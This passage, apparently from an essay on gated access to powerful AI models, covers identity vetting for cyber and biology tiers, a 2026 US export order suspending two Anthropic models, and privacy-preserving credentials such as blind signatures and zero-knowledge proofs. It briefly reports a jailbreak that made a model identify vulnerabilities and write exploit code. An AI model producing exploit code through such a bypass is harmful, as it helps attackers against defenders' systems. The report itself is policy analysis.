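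Anthropic promises not to share the data unless the law requires it to respond to a valid legal process, so a court could order it to identify the person behind an account. Users outside the United States may have more reason to worry, since a foreign government could obtain their documents.

Anthropic says that it uses verification data only to confirm who people are, but it also lets its partners use the data to prevent fraud. In another version of the same page, Anthropic allows Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which would presumably help Persona's other customers too. Most users might accept that purpose, but it goes beyond checking one person's identity once.

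### Defenders who can't get in

Independent researchers can get the lowest tier from either company, but not the higher ones. A freelance tester who needs to write exploits can't apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access as an individual. Registering a company may not be enough, because a firm without an accreditation or a CVE credit needs at least two certified testers. A one-person business could still qualify if it had recently been credited with finding a flaw, so the rule mainly excludes people who are new to the field or whose clients keep their findings secret.

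Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying, so researchers who publish under a pseudonym would have to reveal that the pseudonym is theirs, even if they have years of respected work under it. If that record leaked, they could become easier to find.

Small firms have fewer ways to show that they are careful. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof from a company's own testing team, including the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a security certificate, and a programme that pays people who report flaws and has run for at least a year. A listed company probably has at least one of these already, while a start-up may have to pay for one. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These precautions make sense for a powerful tool, but they cost a small firm more per employee.

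Location can exclude someone completely. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security* reports that the company was also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A hospital's security team in an excluded country can't gain access by submitting better evidence, even though it may face the same attackers as a hospital elsewhere.

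Anthropic refuses photocopies, temporary paper documents and mobile driving licences, so a refugee with only temporary papers would fail the identity check. An American with no government photo identification would also fail, although few people who work in computer security are likely to lack it.

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* limits use to research that an institution has authorised. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company examines applicants' biosafety and security controls, and applicants have to ask their account representative for a form. These requirements suit a university or a drug company, but an amateur biologist, or a retired scientist who does only computer analysis, may have no institution to authorise their work. The restriction is better justified than it would be in cybersecurity, because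 institutions can inspect laboratories and stop dangerous experiments.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts it had already approved, after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked the users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. The fault may have let in people who hadn't completed the check properly, so the removals weren't necessarily false rejections. But qualified users who lost access had to apply again because of OpenAI's mistake.

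### How many people the programmes admit

The companies disclose much more about the applicants they admit than about those they refuse. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it turns down, how many of them appeal, or how many appeals succeed.

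The number of approvals is a poor measure of fairness without the number of applications. OpenAI's 2,000 approvals would be an acceptance rate of 91% if 2,200 organisations had applied, but only 10% if 20,000 had. Even a high acceptance rate could hide unfairness, because people who know they can't meet the rules may never apply. Refusal rates by country and organisation size would be more useful, as would a count of approved accounts that were stolen or that their owners misused.

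OpenAI has argued that vetting makes its decisions fairer. In April it said it wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", such as strong know-your-customer and identity checks, and to automate the process over time. It didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Identity checks are fairly objective, since a passport is either genuine or not. But OpenAI's current rules also consider how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which requires judgement and probably favours large organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the industry, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

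### Vetting compared with a general ban

The companies' best argument is that vetting lets in many defenders whom a general ban would shut out. Suppose 1,000 people want help with writing exploits, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. A ban refuses all of them. If vetting admits 80% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers, it helps 792 defenders and one attacker, and refuses 198 defenders. This is better than a ban if the attacker does less harm than the combined benefit to the 792 defenders.

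The 198 defenders are no worse off than they would have been under a ban. Open access would have helped them, but it would also have helped all 10 attackers. So for a new and dangerous capability, vetting mostly adds access. It removes access when a company moves something people already use into a restricted tier. Anthropic did the opposite in September, when it let everyone use Fable to find vulnerabilities.

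If attackers can get similar help from other models, refusing them prevents less harm, and refusing defenders does more damage because they may have to face attackers with better tools. Both effects are reasons to admit more people as other companies' models catch up. When OpenAI launched its programme, it predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

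The companies have tried to make up for some of the exclusion with subsidies. OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support, starting in the United States with groups such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for work on open-source software. These subsidies help organisations that can pass the checks but can't afford the model, though not people who fail the checks.

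Those people may still benefit through somebody else's access. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its Daybreak models. Anthropic lets approved security firms use its models on a client's behalf if the firm's staff review the results and the client never sees the model's raw output. A small hospital could therefore have its systems tested without submitting anyone's passport, but it would have to pay another company and reveal its weaknesses to that company.

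## The 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI normally decide for themselves which customers to trust with their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that decision when it first barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and then approved customers by name.

### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's central sentence, which required a licence for Anthropic to export either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this requirement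 as a ban on access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those on its own staff.

Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic disabled them for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It could have asked users to declare their citizenship, but some would have lied, and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

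On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick could change the annex "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline.

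The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the release more mildly, as a preview at the government's request for partners whose names OpenAI had shared with officials. But Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a staff memo quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate* that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were choosing who got access without any law or oversight.

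Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, removed the licence requirement entirely, though S&P Global (2026) later called the withdrawal a partial reversal. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

Both models were still offline on 22 June, although some websites had reported that Fable came back around 18 June with identity checks and blocks based on nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) withdrew its own version of the story that day. Anthropic's new privacy policy, which allowed for identity checks on some users, may have made the rumour more credible. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* quotes an Anthropic engineer who said the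 policy had nothing to do with the two models, and points out that most American driving licences don't show citizenship anyway.

### The dispute over the flaw

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

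Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had made Fable identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, blocking Fable denied foreign spies very little, because they could use another model. The test doesn't show what a broader jailbreak could have made Fable do, which was presumably the government's larger worry.

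Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair rules. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that no review by other departments was necessary.

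In the settlement, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Its published commitments include no nationality check. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick also mentioned a commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not explain it.

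### When using a model counts as an export

If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer, American export law treats this as an export to the engineer's country, called a deemed export. Normally the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. Lutnick's order required a licence for every country, so British and Chinese engineers faced the same restriction.

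Lutnick imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell one company privately that it needs a licence. The letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation about military intelligence users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of that regulation odd, because it applies to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order applied worldwide.

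It's also doubtful that using a model is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order departed from the bureau's earlier advice on remote access. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

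The government had two possible answers. One was that access may gradually transfer the technology, because a foreign company can train its own model on a stronger model's replies. The other was that some replies, such as instructions for building a cyber weapon, might themselves count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review counters the first by pointing out that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. The second argument could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it's a weak basis for blocking someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

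Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the models' weights. A control on weights would affect employees who can access them, not ordinary customers. The order therefore probably had a stronger legal basis against Anthropic's foreign researchers than against the outside users it was meant to stop. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

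### Why a passport wouldn't settle it

Accounts of the order differ on whom it covered. Tech Jacks Solutions included green-card holders, who are permanent US residents, and Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that it applied to Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic's phrase "foreign national" could easily be read that way.

The order used the term "foreign person", which has a narrower legal meaning. BIS guidance, *Deemed Export FAQs*, says the deemed-export rules cover students, tourists and workers on temporary visas, but not permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. The guidance dates from before 2013, but Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein also read the current rules as excluding permanent residents.

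So even a perfect record of nationality would not have been enough to apply the order correctly. If two Indian engineers worked at the same company, the one with a green card could use Fable while the one on a work visa could not. A passport check would wrongly refuse the first engineer. Anthropic would have needed every foreign user's immigration status, which is more sensitive than nationality and can change.

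### What the missing record did

American users suffered an exclusion inversion. They lost access to models they were entitled to use because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from people who weren't entitled. This made the order hard to sustain. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress demanded the order's legal basis, the evidence for it and the conditions for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

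If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have cut off foreigners within hours and kept its American customers. European governments would still have complained, as they did, and American firms with staff abroad would still have been harmed. But far fewer people with influence in Washington would have had reason to object, so the exclusion could have lasted much longer.

The different treatment of the two models gives this argument some support. Mythos went to a limited number of organisations, so the government could list them. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a user was foreign, but it could tell whether a user worked for a listed organisation, and the 26 June letter made that the test instead. Access then returned selectively. On 30 June, with the licence requirement gone, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on readmitting its other partners, including foreign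 ones. The public used Fable, for which no such list existed, and access to it returned for everyone at once. But Mythos also had looser safeguards, which would have been a good reason to restrict it for longer regardless of what records Anthropic held.

Anthropic's foreign staff fit the argument less well. American employers have to check each new employee's right to work, so the company could presumably have identified which staff were foreign. Yet the government restored their access before the general public's. Rozenshtein had warned that excluding them could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A record makes selective exclusion possible, but people whose work is hard to replace may still regain access.

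### The case for knowing users' nationality

A verified record could also have protected most users. Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 30 million are Americans or permanent residents and 70 million are foreign, including 1 million from countries of concern. Fable was offline for about 19 days. If all 100 million users were shut out for that long, they would lose about 1.9 billion user-days of access. The table shows how long a more selective order would have to last to cause the same total loss.

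| Order | Users cut off | Days to reach 1.9 billion user-days |
|---|---|---|
| No record, everyone cut off | 100 million | 19 |
| Record, all foreigners barred | 70 million | about 27 |
| Record, only countries of concern barred | 1 million | 1,900 |

With these invented numbers, a record helps overall only if the government uses it to write a narrow order or ends a broad one quickly. After four weeks, a ban on all foreigners would do more total damage than the complete shutdown. A ban limited to countries of concern would take more than five years to do so.

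Lutnick could have named particular countries in June, since the regulation he cited already did. He may have chosen a worldwide order because he knew Anthropic couldn't enforce a narrower one, or because a Chinese spy could recruit someone from another country, such as Canada. Either way, the episode gives little reason to expect better records would have led to a narrower order.

Nationality was also a poor test for the danger officials described. A foreign intelligence service can steal or borrow an American's account, and a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. Anthropic's new filter, which applies to everyone, dealt with the reported flaw more directly.

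Checking Anthropic's own account holders would not have been enough either, because many companies build Claude into their products, and Anthropic may see a request from a software company without knowing who typed it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to work out which foreign employees could reach the models and to consider controls based on users' nationality. The advice is sensible for a company facing penalties, but if enough companies follow it, they will create the records that were missing in June, and a future government could use them to exclude foreigners with much less disruption to Americans.

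### Vetting foreign staff by individual risk

Before the order, officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but they dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which reports this, proposes judging each employee's risk instead. It cites a finding that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A general ban could therefore badly damage the companies it was meant to protect.

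The proposal adapts technology control plans, the written rules that defence firms use to decide who may see controlled technology. The checks would depend on an employee's access:

- Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and of sanctions and similar lists.
- Those who use unreleased models or test them for help with weapons or cyberattacks would also answer questions about their travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries.
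- The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, a review of matters such as debts, and continuing checks.

Companies would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never stored in any file.

This is fairer than a nationality ban because a researcher could qualify through personal conduct. But nationality would still matter indirectly, since a researcher who grew up in China and often visits family there will have more contacts to explain than an equally loyal one from Ohio. Existing law also restricts Chinese nationals directly. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain controlled technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy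 is to refuse them licences. Just Security therefore expects companies to exclude some Chinese employees from weapons-related tests, but not from the models altogether.

The vetting would also create new risks. California generally lets employees request a copy of a background report an outside firm prepares about them. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could keep sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for certain jobs. That would protect counterintelligence sources, but an employee who lost access because of a mistake might never learn what to correct. Foreign spies could also use the files to find people to pressure. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

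### Rules since June

The June executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on releases. When asked how the government could make a company take part, he said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

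No general rule on foreigners' use of AI appears to have followed by early December 2026, apart from the November rule on remote access to chips, which applies to companies.

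## Proving eligibility without revealing identity

In June 2026 Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users the government's order covered. It could have collected everyone's passport and immigration papers, but a digital credential could in principle have let users prove only that the order didn't apply to them. Cryptographers have known how to build such credentials since the 1980s, and seven European countries are now piloting one that proves age.

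*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that a paper identity document gives reasonable privacy when its holder shows it to a person. A doorman, for example, glances at the birth date and soon forgets the name. But a website can copy everything it receives, so a digital credential has to withhold details that are safe to show on paper.

### A blind signature with small numbers

If an official signs the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, the signature copies onto the note inside without the official reading it. A blind signature does the same with numbers. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the method for untraceable payments, and *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a modern version.

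In RSA, a widely used signature system, the issuer publishes two numbers, here n = 33 and e = 3, and keeps a third, d = 7, secret. To sign a message, it raises the message to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, written "mod 33". Anyone can check a signature by cubing it and seeing whether the result mod 33 equals the message.

A holder wants a signature on the number 4, which will serve as a token:

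1. The holder picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and calculates 4 × 2³ = 32.
2. The issuer checks that the holder qualifies, then signs 32. Since 32⁷ mod 33 = 32, it returns 32.
3. The holder divides by the blinding factor and gets 32 / 2 = 16.
4. The verifier receives the message 4 and the signature 16. It calculates 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, so 16³ mod 33 = 4, and the signature is valid.

The method works because the issuer's secret power undoes the cube. Signing 4 × 2³ gives 4⁷ × 2²¹, and 2²¹ mod 33 is 2. Dividing by 2 leaves 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, the signature the issuer would have produced if it had signed 4 openly.

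The issuer saw only 32 and can't work out the message from that, because the message 5 with a blinding factor of 7 would also have given 32 (5 × 7³ = 1,715 = 51 × 33 + 32). If the issuer later sees the token, it can tell that it signed the token, but not for whom.

This example is too small to be secure, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and calculate the secret key. In real systems, n is typically more than 600 digits long. Real systems also scramble the message before signing it. Without that step, a forger could pick 16, cube it modulo 33 to get 4, and claim that 16 is a signature on 4.

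An issuer can't check a message it can't read, so the key it signs with has to determine what the signature certifies. An issuer that certifies both adults and nurses needs a separate key for each. The verifier also has to record which tokens it has already accepted, since a token is a number that anyone can copy.

### Privacy Pass

Cloudflare and Apple already use blind signatures in Privacy Pass, which spares people some of the puzzles that websites use to stop bots. According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), the issuers sign tokens for users who have solved a puzzle or whose device the manufacturer vouches for. The user's browser later gives a token to a website, which can check it with the issuer's public key without contacting the issuer. The token doesn't show that a person is using the device.

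The issuer has a record of who asked for tokens, when and how many, and the website can check that a token is valid and who issued it. Even if they compare records, the signatures don't help them match a visit to a person.

A dishonest issuer could still cheat by signing Alice's tokens with a key it uses for nobody else. A token valid under that key would identify her to any website that received it. Porcelli proposes that the user's software accept only keys from a public list that is the same for everyone.

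### Revealing one line of a document

A driving licence contains a dozen facts, unlike a blind token, which carries only one. Selective disclosure lets the holder show a single fact from the licence. The issuer adds a random salt to each entry, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove their age, the holder sends the signed list with the entry "over 18: yes" and its salt. The website hashes the entry with its salt and checks that the result is in the list. Because the website doesn't have the other salts, it can't test guesses about the remaining entries the way a thief can with a file of hashed telephone numbers.

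But the signed list is the same every time. If Alice shows it to a bookmaker and a dating site, they can use its signature to link her visits, even if neither knows her name.

Wallet designers have dealt with this by giving each holder a batch of copies, each with its own salts, keys and signature, and using each copy once. Two websites that compare copies then find no match. But the issuer made all the copies, so if it kept records, it and a website could together identify the visitor. *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*, from the digital rights network EDRi, lists salts, hashes, public keys, signatures and timestamps among the details that would identify a user.

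Cryptographers have raised this objection to the European Union's planned identity wallet. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) write that current wallet proposals rest on classic signature schemes and would benefit greatly from anonymous credentials. Other experts have argued that the wallet's design can't comply with EU law, which requires unlinkability when a service doesn't need to know who someone is.

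The European Commission's *Threat Model* for its age-checking app accepts that such matching is possible with single-use copies. It rates the remaining risk as low because matching would require a regulated issuer to keep records secretly and a website to cooperate. That reasoning is more reassuring about a rogue employee than about a government that legally requires issuers to keep the records.

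### Proving a secret without showing it

An anonymous credential removes the need to trust the issuer's record-keeping. The holder gets one signature, keeps it secret, and gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

In a simple version, Alice proves that she knows a secret number. Her secret is 7, and she publishes 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. With the much larger numbers used in practice, nobody could work back from the published number to the secret.

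1. Alice picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. Alice calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ mod 23. Both are 8.

Alice's random number, 4, masks her secret in the answer. An impostor could prepare for one challenge but not for all 11, and real systems allow so many challenges that an impostor has almost no chance of guessing the right one. The verifier learns nothing it can use, because it could have invented the same exchange alone by choosing the challenge and answer first and then calculating the opening number, 16, from them.

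Alice's published 13 would identify her if she used it everywhere, so an anonymous credential hides that number inside the proof too.

Proving age involves a much longer statement and different mathematics. The holder has to prove something like "I have a document with a valid signature from a recognised issuer, and the birth date in it is no later than 5 December 2008." Software can write dates as numbers, so 14 March 1999 becomes 19990314, and the proof shows that this number is no greater than 20081205. The software turns the whole check, including the signature, into a long series of additions and multiplications called a circuit, then proves that the circuit outputs "yes" for inputs the website never sees.

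If a website could recognise a returning user and ask whether they were born before any date it chose, it could find their exact birthday in 16 questions, because each answer could halve the roughly 36,525 possible birthdays in a century. The EU app prevents this by offering a fixed statement, "over 18". The EFF argues that in places without strong privacy law, little limits what a website can ask for from a digital ID, and a zero-knowledge proof doesn't change that.

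Google's Longfellow system has made these proofs much easier to introduce. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat explain in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, a presentation to an internet standards meeting, that the system works with the signatures and document formats issuers already use, so nobody needs a new document. A phone can produce a proof in under a second, according to Porcelli. Google published the code in July 2025 (Stapelberg 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). In September 2026 it handed the project to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe (Shelat 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*).

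| Method | Issuer learns | Verifier learns | Together they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure, one reusable copy | Who holds the credential | The chosen fact, and a signature it can recognise again | Who made each visit |
| Selective disclosure, single-use copies | Who holds the credential | The chosen fact | Who made each visit, if the issuer kept records |
| Blind-signed token | Who asked for tokens, and when | That the token is valid, and who issued it | Nothing more from the signature |
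| Anonymous credential with a zero-knowledge proof | Who holds the credential | The chosen fact | Nothing more from the proof |

### The European age app and wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The European Commission designed a simpler age app for use until then. According to the Commission's *How It Works*, a user first proves their age to an issuer with a national electronic identity, a passport scan and selfie, a visit to a service point such as a post office, or the app of an organisation that already knows them, such as a bank. The issuer then sends the user's phone a batch of signed statements that contain only the result of the age check.

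The European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications* recommend batches of 30 statements and require users to prove their identity again at least every three months. A website checks each statement against a downloaded list of approved issuers, so the issuer doesn't find out about the visit. *TechDispatch #3/2025*, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, explains that if the website asked the issuer every time instead, the issuer could build a profile of each user.

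The European Commission at first only recommended zero-knowledge proofs, and EDRi criticised it for leaving them optional. In August 2026 its *EU Age Verification Blueprint* made them the mandatory method, with single-use copies as a fallback. Websites have to accept both, so the strength of a user's protection can depend on their phone. In April, Biometric Update reported that the proofs were ready on Android but not on iPhones.

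France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system. In November, the European Commission added links to instructions for testing the Danish and French versions. The European Commission (2026) explained in April that countries can offer the system as a separate app or build it into their wallets. But EDRi reports that several governments don't plan to follow the Commission's design, and that the Danish app contains code the public can't inspect.

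The full wallet is further behind. Porcelli found that the EU's reference wallet includes a software library that supports Longfellow, but the wallet app doesn't turn it on. The wallet does require organisations that ask for data to register, which should make abusive requests easier to trace. Any website can ask the age app for a proof, which the Commission accepts because a dishonest site learns only that somebody is over 18.

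### Personhood credentials

Some services want to limit each person to one account but don't need to know anyone's age. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is human. Each issuer would give a person at most one. The holder could use a different pseudonym on every website, and nobody could connect the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer shared their records.

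Software can create such a pseudonym by combining a secret in the credential with the website's name in a calculation that nobody can reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one forum, so they can't simply rejoin after a ban. Their pseudonym on another website looks unrelated.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who counts as a person online. This slightly weakens the limit on accounts per person. With five issuers, one person could hold five credentials and open five accounts, but a fraudster who wants 10,000 accounts would still need credentials from at least 2,000 people.

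The idea depends on enrolment that software can't fake, such as an in-person appointment or a check of a physical document, and on wallets that enforce the limit. Porcelli, who proposes issuing Privacy Pass tokens to people with an EU wallet, points out that the wallet's current design lets users delete a pseudonym and create another, so a person could collect a new allowance of tokens each time.

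### Revoking a credential without tracing its holder

An issuer may need to cancel a credential because it was stolen or its holder no longer qualifies. The obvious method is to publish a list of cancelled serial numbers, but then every holder has to reveal a serial number so the website can look it up. *ShadowPath* (2026) explains that even a list position that means nothing by itself can link a holder's visits if two websites both see it.

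*ShadowPath* proposes moving the lookup to the holder's phone. The phone keeps a copy of the registry's state, finds its own entry there, and sends the website a zero-knowledge proof that the credential behind the age proof is still valid. The website can require a recent version of the registry, but the proof doesn't reveal which entry the phone checked. The drawback is that every phone has to keep its copy current.

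The EU age app mostly avoids revocation by letting credentials expire. This suits proof of age because an adult remains an adult. The main danger is that someone steals an issuer's signing key and uses it to forge proofs. The Commission estimates that forged proofs could circulate for up to three months in countries that don't add a revocation list.

Three months would be far too long for access to a powerful hacking tool. If Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that an approved customer was attacking hospitals, it would want to cut the customer off that day. A company could issue credentials that last only a day, but users would then have to contact the issuer daily, and the issuer would learn more about when they are active.

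### Lending and selling

Privacy also makes credential sharing harder to catch. A bank can detect that somebody has used the same card in Paris and Tokyo within an hour, but a website that can't link visits won't detect 500 people using the same anonymous credential.

The Commission's threat model describes "attestation as a service", in which adults take money to complete the identity check for other people's phones. Issuers should limit how often one person can enrol, and each enrolment supplies only one phone. If an issuer allowed four enrolments every three months, a seller could keep one credential and supply three customers, so a thousand sellers could supply 3,000 teenagers in that period.

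The threat model also relies on the limit of 30 single-use statements, but Porcelli notes that holders may reuse a credential for zero-knowledge proofs until it expires. A teenager with a newer phone might therefore never run out of proofs. The proofs that protect privacy best thus also remove a limit on sharing.

When someone uses a phone to pass an age check on a laptop, the app's default method uses Bluetooth to confirm that the devices are close together. This stops a teenager from sending the code on the screen to an adult in another city, but it can't stop an adult in the same room from helping. The Commission considered scanning the user's face at every check but rejected this as a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

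Limiting each person to one pseudonym per website would discourage selling more effectively, because sellers would give up their own account on that site. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear where no such limit exists, with people verifying accounts and handing them to bots. But the pseudonym lets a website link all of a person's visits, which isn't necessary for a simple age check.

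### Tying a credential to a phone

To stop copied credentials from working, the issuer can tie each one to a secret key in the phone's security chip. The website sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, and a thief who has copied only the credential can't produce the signature. But the website needs the matching public key to check the signature, and if that key stays the same, it identifies the person as well as a name would.

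With single-use copies, the phone creates a new key for each copy. With Longfellow, the phone uses one key and proves that the chip signed the website's number, without revealing the key. Both methods bind the credential to the device without giving websites anything to compare.

Some older phones have no suitable chip. The Commission doesn't require one because it thought excluding these phones would be worse than the risk of copying. An issuer that certified access to more dangerous tools might reasonably require the chip, and people with cheap phones would then lose access.

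### Addresses and timing

Even with a perfect proof, the website sees the user's network address. If Alice reads a forum and visits a pornography site from the same address, the two sites can link her visits without looking at the proof. Of the measures Porcelli considers, only Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays, hides the address, but many websites already treat Tor users with suspicion.

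Timing can also reveal who someone is. If 10,000 people collect tokens on Monday but only three do so in the minute before a visit, an issuer and a website that share their logs may narrow the visitor to those three. To make this harder, the user's software can collect tokens well before the visit.

In Porcelli's design, tokens that people collect in advance work on any participating website, so a dishonest site could take a visitor's token and use it elsewhere. Tying each token to one site prevents this, but the user then has to fetch the token during the visit, so the issuer learns when the visit happens.

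EDRi also worries about who runs the app. The Commission recommends that an organisation that issues the proofs also provide the app that presents them. Controlling both steps makes it easier for that organisation to watch how people use their proofs.

Anonymous credentials no longer hide a user's identity if the user logs in under a real name or pays with a card. An AI company that accepted them would still see every prompt, and a security team's prompts often mention the systems the team is protecting.

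### Why small groups are hard to hide in

Even without such clues, a credential can hide its holder only among the other people who could have shown it. The size of this anonymity set gives the protection in bits:

bits = log₂(number of possible holders)

Each bit is one yes-or-no question that an observer would have to answer, if each answer halved the group.

| Anonymity set | Bits |
|---|---|
| 40 vetted organisations | 5.3 |
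| 2,000 vetted organisations | 11.0 |
| 10 million adults with an age app | 23.3 |

About six well-chosen questions can identify one organisation out of 40. The language of a request might narrow the candidates to ten, the hours of activity to four, and the software involved to one. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because the clues come from outside the proof.

Uneven use weakens the set further. If one of the 40 organisations makes 61% of the requests and the other 39 make 1% each, the average uncertainty falls from 5.3 bits to about 3.0. An observer who always guesses the largest organisation is right 61% of the time.

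Extra facts narrow the group further. When the EU app falls back on a single-use copy, the website sees who issued it, which usually reveals the user's country. If 5 million people in France and 20,000 in Cyprus used this fallback, a French user would have 22.3 bits of protection and a Cypriot 14.3. That is still plenty for an age check, but a tier for vetted power companies might have only one or two members in a small country, so revealing the country would identify the company or narrow it to two.

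Anonymous credentials therefore suit large groups, such as adults or citizens. The most restricted AI tiers are small by design, so a provider could hide their members better by admitting more people than by improving the proof of eligibility.

### What the method can't fix

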